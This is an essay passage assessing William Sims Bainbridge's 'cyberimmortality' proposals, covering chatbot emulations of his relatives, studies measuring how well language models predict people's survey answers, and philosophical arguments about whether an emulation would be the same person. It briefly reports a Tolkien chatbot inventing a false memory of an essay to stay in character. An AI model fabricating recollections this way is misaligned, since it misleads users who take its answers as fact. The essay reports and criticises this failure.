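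Another of his trials counts against that guess. Lucy's mother, an early woman doctor, treated patients in an electric bath, a method that medicine has also abandoned. When Bainbridge asked about the bath, the chatbot called her work "groundbreaking". The conversion may have dropped the theory about the gut, as it did the lamp. Looking for the theory in the list, or asking the surgeon directly about intestinal stasis, would help to settle this. Whatever the cause, the omission makes the imitation less faithful, because a belief that almost no one still holds helps to distinguish a person.

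Bainbridge recreated his great-grandfather, a clergyman, from a long poem about weddings published in 1874. Asked how his marriage would develop, the simulated clergyman predicted that it would grow "stronger and more fulfilling". The real marriage ran into trouble about a decade after the poem was published, and the clergyman and his wife, Lucy, lived apart for the last two decades of his life. Better software would not have helped, because nothing in an 1874 poem could reveal this. The real man might have given the same answer in 1874, but so might almost any clergyman, so the answer is poor evidence that the program had captured him in particular.

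An online chatbot of J. R. R. Tolkien was less trustworthy than "Lucy", who admitted that she couldn't recall, because it invented a memory of a real event to stay in character. Bainbridge wrote to it as the linguist Angus McIntosh, his uncle by marriage and a former student of Tolkien's, and asked about McIntosh's essay on a four-letter word in *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The chatbot claimed to have come across the essay and identified the word as an obscenity, but the word was "know". Bainbridge still judged that the chatbot did "an excellent job emulating Tolkien".

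These are single demonstrations. Bainbridge chose the questions, knew the answers and gave no scores. He did not ask the chatbot to play Lucy without her book, so nobody can tell how much the book contributed. In what he called a test of reliability, he asked "Campbell" to define science fiction four times but changed the text each time, so the differences between the definitions could come from the text or from chance. The trials are useful for finding faults, which he reports candidly, but they cannot show how often an emulation portrays someone accurately.

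Nearly all of them also used prose rather than his main method of recording people. In 2024 he and Stevenson mentioned uploading a list of predictions a respondent had rated extremely positive. They called chatbots an increasingly reasonable way to emulate the owner of a mindfile, but did not report how closely the replies matched anyone's views.

### Linking the records of family and friends

Bainbridge concluded from the family trials that nobody should be emulated alone. He argued in Terasem's journal that human minds are full of shared culture and events, so a record should connect people who knew one another and include how each saw the others. He expects future systems to let several simulated people talk together.

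His example is the wedding of his aunt Barbara to McIntosh in September 1939. Starting from a photograph and a newspaper report, he traced most of the bridesmaids and ushers through obituaries, gravestone websites, a school newspaper and a genealogy. Some of what he found shows why links matter. One woman in the photograph had a husband whose Wikipedia article has little about his private life, but an obituary adds that he credited her with his recovery from the war and threatened to refuse an award unless the magazine pictured them together.

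Other people also remember what the subject can't. June's diary records her son John crawling at ten months and crying in a lift on his first trip to a shoe shop. Outsiders can correct a family's mistakes. The Bainbridges believed that their old house, Bailiwick, took its name from the circus owner James Bailey, until a local historian sent them a manuscript that traced the name to Benoni Baley, who built the house in 1743.

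However, linked records would not have prevented most of the failures in Bainbridge's trials, because the lamp, the Dakota relatives, the wedding joke and the theory about the gut were all in the texts he had uploaded. Links would help with gaps like Tolkien's, where the missing essay was in someone else's papers. Bainbridge did not compare an emulation built from one person's records with one that also used the family's records, so the benefit of linking them is a reasonable guess.

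Linking can also make an emulation less accurate. In 1965 a fire killed June's elder son, his wife and their daughter. The family kept the deaths from June, whose memory was failing, and Barbara read June her son's old letters as if they had just arrived. A program that drew on the whole family's records would give the emulation of June knowledge she never had. To emulate her accurately, it would have to keep track of what each person knew and when.

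### Controlled tests on living people

Researchers can score an emulation properly when its subject is alive to give the right answers. Park, Zou, Shaw and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the study behind the Stanford article mentioned earlier. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to the language model GPT-4o and had it predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

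People are not perfectly consistent, so the participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart. They repeated their own answers about 81% of the time, and the model matched them about 69% of the time. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.85, where 1 would mean that the model predicted people as well as they repeated themselves. The researchers also tried giving the model less information:

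| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| The full interview | 0.85 |
| A random fifth of the interview | 0.79 |
| Age, sex, race and political ideology | 0.71 |
| A short self-description | 0.70 |

More information about a person improved the predictions, but with diminishing returns. Predictions from four basic facts scored 0.71. Using a fifth of the interview raised the score by 0.08, and using the rest added only 0.06. On economic games, which record what people do with money instead of what they say, predictions from the full interview scored 0.66.

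The score of 0.85 counts matching answers on a survey, whereas Rothblatt's psychologists would judge a whole personality over 25 hours of conversation. Exceeding her threshold of 0.8 on the survey therefore doesn't show that the experiment succeeded by her standard.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), by Toubia, Gui, Peng and colleagues, comes closer to Bainbridge's method because it uses questionnaires. It contains answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions on personality, attitudes, thinking skills and economic choices. Models given one person's answers predicted that person's responses to questions not in the record with about 72% accuracy. When people answered the same questions again, they matched their own earlier answers with 82% accuracy. This measure gives partial credit for near misses, so the percentages are not comparable with those of Park and colleagues.

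In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), the same group set a harder test. Peng, Toubia and colleagues ran 19 new studies on members of this panel and on their simulated twins, and compared 164 outcomes. On average, people's answers correlated with their twins' at only about 0.2, so the twins accounted for roughly 4% of the differences between people (0.2 squared). The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

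Accuracy can be high while this correlation is low because people agree about many things. A model that always gives the typical answer will often be right about each person, even though its answers don't reflect how people differ. Those differences matter most for cyberimmortality, so the correlation is more relevant than accuracy. The detailed records helped the models predict how people would differ from one another, but did little to improve predictions of the exact answer a particular person would give.

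These results give Bainbridge's technical assumption limited support. A record of someone's answers contains information that a model can use to predict their other answers, and a longer record can contain more. The studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models may predict better from the same data. None of the studies tested a record as large as he proposed. The 500 questions in *Twin-2K-500* are about 1% of his 44,000. Researchers could test whether the additional answers improve predictions by giving a model 500, 4,000 and then 40,000 of a volunteer's answers and scoring it each time on questions left out of the record. Bainbridge would be a good first subject because he had already answered about 100,000 questions by 2004.

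## Would the emulation be the same person?

Even if a program predicted every answer a person would give, that person might still be dead. Accuracy measures how closely an emulation resembles someone, but cyberimmortality means that the person goes on living. Bainbridge relies on the pattern view to infer survival from resemblance.

### The pattern view

Bainbridge's 2004 essay closes with the claim that people are "dynamic patterns of information". Consciousness, on his account, is no supernatural soul. It arises because a human mind handles meanings complex enough to include a concept of itself. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

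1. A person is a changing pattern of information.
2. Such a pattern is conscious if it is complex enough to represent itself.
3. Information can pass from one medium to another.
4. Therefore a computer could run the pattern that now runs in a person's brain, and the result would be conscious.
5. Therefore the person would survive in the computer.

Copying a person's pattern lets them survive only if whoever has the pattern is the original person, not someone else exactly like them. Bainbridge does not argue for this. He seems to think it follows from the statement that a person is a pattern, but that statement has two readings. It may mean that each person has a distinctive pattern, which hardly anyone would deny, or that a person is nothing more than the pattern, which is the point in dispute. His method also requires that questionnaire answers and written memories capture enough of the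 pattern.

Bainbridge (2014) argued more fully in *Identity Expansion and Transcendence* that a person must be a configuration of atoms and not the atoms themselves, since most people who ever lived are dead, yet all their atoms still exist. He added that, seen from inside, a person is the data passing through the nervous system, not the neurons. The point about atoms is a good one, but it shows only that a person can't exist without the right arrangement, not that the same arrangement somewhere else would be the same person. A computer would not reproduce the arrangement of atoms anyway, so his case has to rest on the claim about data.

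He offered two other arguments for the pattern view. The first is that our minds do not feel identical to our bodies, which he considered a valid perception that religions had expressed primitively as the soul. The second is that the view suits an age in which prosperous people keep much of their lives on computers. The feeling is weak evidence, because a brain could produce it even if the mind were not separable from the brain. Suiting the age explains the view's appeal but is not evidence that it is true. Bainbridge was more cautious here than in 2004, writing that the doctrine of souls is primitive "if this conceptualization is factually correct".

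### One person in many places

Bainbridge expected a recorded personality to break up into fairly independent pieces on a computing network, which would communicate or rejoin from time to time. He named this identity diffusion, and described the result as "no longer a star but a nebula". Most people who hope to upload a mind imagine one person moving into one machine, an idea he called old-fashioned in 2004. He admitted that a diffused person might be incoherent, but thought they could also become greater than any ordinary individual.

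Bainbridge also argued that such a person would be wherever their senses collect input, because that is where people feel located. If a mind runs in a laboratory but sees through a robot in the ocean, its consciousness is in the ocean, and returns to the laboratory if the robot sinks. This account works as long as one mind controls the robot from a distance. But if part of the person runs inside the robot and loses contact for a year, it will have memories that the rest lacks, and Bainbridge gives no rule for deciding whether there are then two people.

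In a lecture published in 2008, Bainbridge proposed calling computer duplicates of people "cyclones", short for "cybernetic clones". He enjoyed the contradiction, since a clone is an exact copy and a cyclone is a whirlwind that keeps changing shape. He guessed that people would outlive their bodies by transforming themselves and taking several forms at once.

Bainbridge illustrated this with his own 24 characters in virtual worlds, 21 of them in the game *World of Warcraft*. Maxrohn, an elderly priest, is a little more pessimistic than Bainbridge and is named after an uncle, Max Rohn, who was an Episcopal priest. Catullus, a younger and more aggressive priest, draws on the Roman poet, Bainbridge's Latin teacher and a cantata by Carl Orff. Bainbridge's wife created another character and named her after a younger sister. He noted that players see such characters in different ways. His daughters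 never thought of themselves as the plumber Mario, who was more like a friend, toy or puppet to them.

Bainbridge's characters show that one person can express himself in many ways, and that each of these can draw on other people. They don't show that a character could continue his life after his death, because he was alive and playing all of them. It is also unclear who would survive if software kept Maxrohn going, since the character would preserve something of Bainbridge's uncle as well as of Bainbridge. A likeness can combine two people, but that is hard to understand as the survival of one man.

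### Does self-image decide what survives?

Bainbridge (2006) wrote, "What you think you are determines what you want to immortalize." People who identify with their values will want those values recorded in interviews and questionnaires, while people who identify with their deeds will want a software agent or robot to continue them. Bainbridge also considered religious believers, who might expect the soul to move at death to the new home most like its old one, which would be the emulation.

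This is sensible advice about what to record, but it doesn't work as an account of survival, because people can be wrong about what they are. A woman who thinks of herself as her life's work does not survive just because a robot finishes that work. She may still get what she wanted, and that could be enough for her if she cared more about the work than about her own future experience.

Bamford and Danaher (2017) go further in this direction in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, connecting mind uploading with the social construction of identity. A society could agree to let an emulation keep the original person's name, property and marriage, but this would not settle whether someone who is dying and hopes to wake up in a computer would actually do so.

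### Four things that could persist

Bainbridge uses "immortality" to mean several outcomes, and his arguments look stronger when he does not distinguish between them. At least four different things might persist after a death.

Bainbridge called the memory of a person the weakest form of immortality. In 2014 he gave the example of Julius Caesar, whose writings people still read and whose face they know from sculptures. He described three "solutions" to death: reproduction, which continues a person's genes; incorporation, in which the dead live on through the society they helped; and information, which is the pattern view. He recommended investing in all three, since none requires belief in the supernatural. However, reproduction and incorporation do not keep the dead person alive.

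A person's projects can also continue after the person dies. In 1986 Bainbridge asked 894 Harvard students to rate 125 possible goals of space exploration, and he wrote a program for his Apple IIe to sort the goals into clusters. The program sometimes ran for 36 hours, including while he slept, and he called it an extension of himself. Had he died overnight, it would have finished the job, but nobody would have said that he was still alive. In 2013 he outlined a scheme in which a living person controls an avatar of someone who has died. This would not keep the dead person alive either. The avatar may uphold the dead person's reputation, but any experience belongs to the person at the controls.

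A third possibility is a program that behaves like the person. The psychologist Chris Stout proposed one in *Emmortality*, a 1990s essay. His program would read what its user read, take psychological tests about the user, and answer random questions alongside the user to correct its mistakes. Stout wanted it for the benefit of others, and wrote that this was not an immortality "that a subject gets to enjoy". He would have loved to talk to a computer version of his grandparents, but accepted that it would not be them.

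The last is the continued life of the same subject, so that the person who answered the questions has further experiences. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the legal scholar John Danaher points out that two beings can both be conscious without either having any special stake in the other. He argues that people want uploading to preserve their own stream of experience.

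| What persists | What it requires | How far Bainbridge's arguments reach |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the person | Survivors and a good record | All the way, even without an emulation |
| The person's projects | Someone or something to carry them on | All the way for tasks that software can do |
| Behaviour like the person's | An accurate emulation | Part of the way, since tests show limited accuracy |
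| The life of the same subject | Further experience for the person who died | Only if the unargued premise of the pattern view is true |

Bainbridge's claim that a computer duplicate might be more like him than he is himself belongs in the third row. Likeness comes in degrees, so a copy might resemble a man's usual self more closely than he does on a bad day, but it can't be more identical to him than he is.

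### Running the file twice

Someone could run the same mindfile on two machines, or run it while its owner is still alive. If the pattern is the person, each copy has an equal claim to be that person. But the copies would soon have different experiences, and deleting one wouldn't harm the other, so they are two people and can't both be the original person.

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines that a machine scans Dave's brain without damaging it and starts a digital copy, DigiDave. BioDave, the man who walks away, naturally considers himself the original and keeps Dave's house and friends. If DigiDave is not Dave in this case, it is hard to see why destroying BioDave would turn DigiDave into Dave. Chalmers also argues that if he had a perfect twin and someone killed him but spared the twin, he would still die, even if the twin shared his organisation exactly.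 Terasem has created a crude version of such a copy in BINA48, which existed alongside the woman it was modelled on.

The neurologist Steven Novella reached a similar conclusion in a 2007 blog post, *Digital Immortality*. He saw no scientific reason why a machine could not be conscious, but thought that an uploaded mind would be "just a copy", even if it sincerely believed that it was the original. He thought survival would require continuity, so he proposed connecting an artificial brain to a living one, much as the two halves of the brain are connected, and letting them work as one mind for years. Eventually the biological part might provide only 0.1% of the whole, and its death would hardly matter. This method would not help Bainbridge's main clients, who will die before anyone can build the artificial half and whose records will go unused for decades.

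Martine Rothblatt defended the copies in a 2009 essay for the IEET. She described identity as a "fuzzy cloud" that covers every place where a person's mannerisms, memories, feelings, beliefs and values are found. She also offered a proof: if a person's identity equals the state of their mind, and that state equals the state of their mindclone's mind, then the person's identity equals the mindclone's. She called this the associative law, but it is the transitive law. The same law implies that if a person equals each of two mindclones, the mindclones equal each other, which is false once they have different experiences. The proof also conflicts with her description of identity as a cloud. If identity is a matter of degree, small differences can add up over a series of comparisons, and the transitive law no longer holds.

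She has a better reply to the complaint that no copy will be exact. She pointed out that nobody keeps every aspect of their identity from one day to the next, and that people forget most of what happened yesterday. Yiddish literature survived when volunteers digitised its crumbling books, and it would have survived even if they had saved only 98% of it. She is right that survival does not require perfect preservation, but people who change from day to day keep the same living brain, and the question is whether they could survive without it. She added that we don't doubt the identity of patients with amnesia or dementia until the last stages of Alzheimer's disease. This counts against the pattern view, because if we judge that a man who has lost most of his memories is still the same man, we must be basing that judgement on something other than those memories, presumably his body.

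Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a solution that Bainbridge could use. Parfit imagined surgeons moving the two halves of his brain into two new bodies, each of which wakes up with his memories and character. He cannot be both people, because they are two. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, most people would say that he had lived, and the survival of both halves can hardly be worse than the survival of one. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connection, such as memories, intentions, beliefs and character, rather than identity. He thought that any cause of this connection would do, including a machine.

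If Parfit is right, the possibility of two copies is not a problem, and a dying person could regard an emulation as about as good as survival without claiming that it is survival. But Parfit's standard for a strong link is at least half the psychological connections that hold from one day to the next in the life of nearly every actual person. There is no agreed way to count such connections in Bainbridge's record, but its planned thousand written memories are a small fraction of what an adult remembers. Beliefs and tastes would add to the total. With present methods, Parfit's argument supports the case for a detailed brain copy much more than the case for a questionnaire.

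Another way to deal with duplicates is a closest-continuer theory, which holds that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. An emulation could then count once the original is dead, but someone's survival would depend on whether a technician in another building had started a second copy. Michael Cerullo, in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Not All Theories of Consciousness Are Created Equal*, argues instead that identity can branch. He cites patients whose surgeons cut the connections between the two halves of the brain, and maintains that the usual alternatives have consequences just as strange. These cases weaken the idea that a mind can never divide, but they are poor evidence about copies because both halves of the brain existed before the surgery.

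### Different minds, same answers

Another objection is that two people may give the same answers for different reasons, so a record of the answers does not determine which mind produced them. This is a bigger problem for Bainbridge's approach than for brain scanning.

Bainbridge encountered this problem himself in a 2026 article in Terasem's journal. He examined a LifeNaut user who thought that regular commercial flights to the Moon were slightly unlikely and would be slightly good. He could not tell whether this person had lost hope in space travel or had never been interested in it. Those would be quite different people, and an emulation would have to match one or the other. When he gave a chatbot another user's favourite experiences, it turned the phrase "take care of a baby" into several general questions and answers about patience and empathy. The user may have meant something else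 entirely. Bainbridge warned that a chatbot's replies are not always authentic expressions of the person.

Francis Erdman, an independent scholar with a background in software, proposed a way to quantify the problem in the 2025 volume of Terasem's journal. He used Shannon entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits, to compare the information in a system's hidden states with the information in its outputs. He proposed that a system can't be conscious if its outputs contain more information than its hidden states. This test rules out very little, because outputs determined by the hidden states alone can never contain more information than those states, so even a thermostat would pass.

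The same comparison is more useful for measuring what a record leaves out. Suppose a mind has four equally likely states and answers yes in two of them and no in the others. It holds 2 bits, but its answer records only 1. More questions could recover the other bit if they distinguish between states that gave the same first answer. Stout estimated that the brain has about 10¹⁵ connections and counted one bit for each. Bainbridge's 44,000 answers hold at most one bit for every 7.6 billion of those connections. The comparison is unfair to him, since much of a brain's wiring must be common to everyone or irrelevant to character. But nobody knows how much, so nobody can calculate how many answers would be enough.

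The best reply comes from Chalmers, who calls rebuilding a mind from records "reconstructive uploading". In *Uploading*, a longer version of the same paper, he suggests that a superintelligence might go a long way with brain scans, recordings, writings and the testimony of others, because all human minds are built on similar lines, which rules out most possibilities. The tests on living people give this some support, as models can predict answers that are not in the record. However, guesses based on what people are generally like owe the least to the individual. Chalmers also has in mind a reconstruction that matches the inner organisation of the original brain, which a questionnaire does not record.

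Even then, Chalmers leaves open whether the original person would survive. On an optimistic view, rebuilding Einstein would be like waking him from a long coma, while on a pessimistic view it would produce a copy. Chalmers also worries that our successors may not want to rebuild everyone who left records. Leaving money in a bank might not help, because the financial system may not last. His own strategy for being rebuilt is to write about the subject.

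### Would anyone be there?

An emulation could act exactly like someone but experience nothing. In that case, the person would not have survived, even if the problems of duplicates and missing information were solved.

Bainbridge holds that a mind complex enough to form a concept of itself is conscious. Current language models raise a problem for this claim because they can describe themselves at length. If that is sufficient, they may be conscious before anyone gives them a mindfile. One model could then play John W. Campbell and later Great-grandmother Lucy, and it would be natural to attribute any experience to the model rather than to either of them. If describing oneself is not sufficient, Bainbridge needs to explain what else is required and how a questionnaire could capture it.

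According to the AI-drafted summary of David Pearce's talk in Terasem's 2026 issue, his doubts about digital minds rest on the binding problem, which is how a brain's 86 billion neurons give a person the experience of one unified scene. He knows of no way an ordinary digital computer could do this, and suspects that brains do it through quantum effects. He concedes that this is a conjecture and faces strong objections, chiefly that such effects should break down too quickly in warm tissue. Pearce thinks behaviour can't show whether a machine is conscious, so he would want a direct link between the machine and a mind known to be conscious.

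Erdman disagrees with Pearce about the physics, but his view also counts against Bainbridge's. In his article for Terasem, he rejects quantum explanations and argues that consciousness depends on the brain's ordinary electromagnetic field. The field changes during deep sleep and anaesthesia but never switches off, which in his view is why the same person wakes up. He holds that a perfect replica started later would seem the same to everyone else but would be a different subject, and that an upload would have to reproduce the field itself, "not merely behavior or synaptic maps". His theory is still a hypothesis, and an unbroken field alone does not prove that the subject continues. But the theory offers a reason for treating sleep differently from decades in storage, which the pattern view cannot do.

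Chalmers has the best-known argument on the other side. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. Consciousness would have to vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain. It is hard to believe that replacing a single neuron would end it. It is also hard to believe that it would fade, because the person would go on insisting that everything looked normal while losing most of their experience. Chalmers concludes that consciousness would probably remain, and that a full digital copy of a brain would be conscious too.

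Chalmers's gradual-replacement argument applies only when the copy matches the brain part by part. He defends functionalism, the theory that consciousness depends on a system's internal causal organisation. Bainbridge's functional approach, despite its name, does not copy the brain's organisation. No series of small replacements leads from a woman's brain to a language model given her answers, so she could accept Chalmers's argument and still doubt that the model feels anything. Cerullo's case for conscious uploads has the same limit. He is confident about machines organised like brains and considers a machine with an alien structure a harder case, though he thinks it would probably be conscious.

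At Terasem's colloquium, the writer Gregory Stock, who is building an avatar of himself with Hanson Robotics, asked whether any of this matters if the avatar believes it is conscious and nobody can tell it from the original. For a grieving family, it may not matter much. People judge one another's consciousness largely by behaviour, but they can also rely on their shared biology, which an emulation lacks. The emulation's own testimony is little help, because a program that accurately imitates a conscious person will claim to be conscious whether or not it is.
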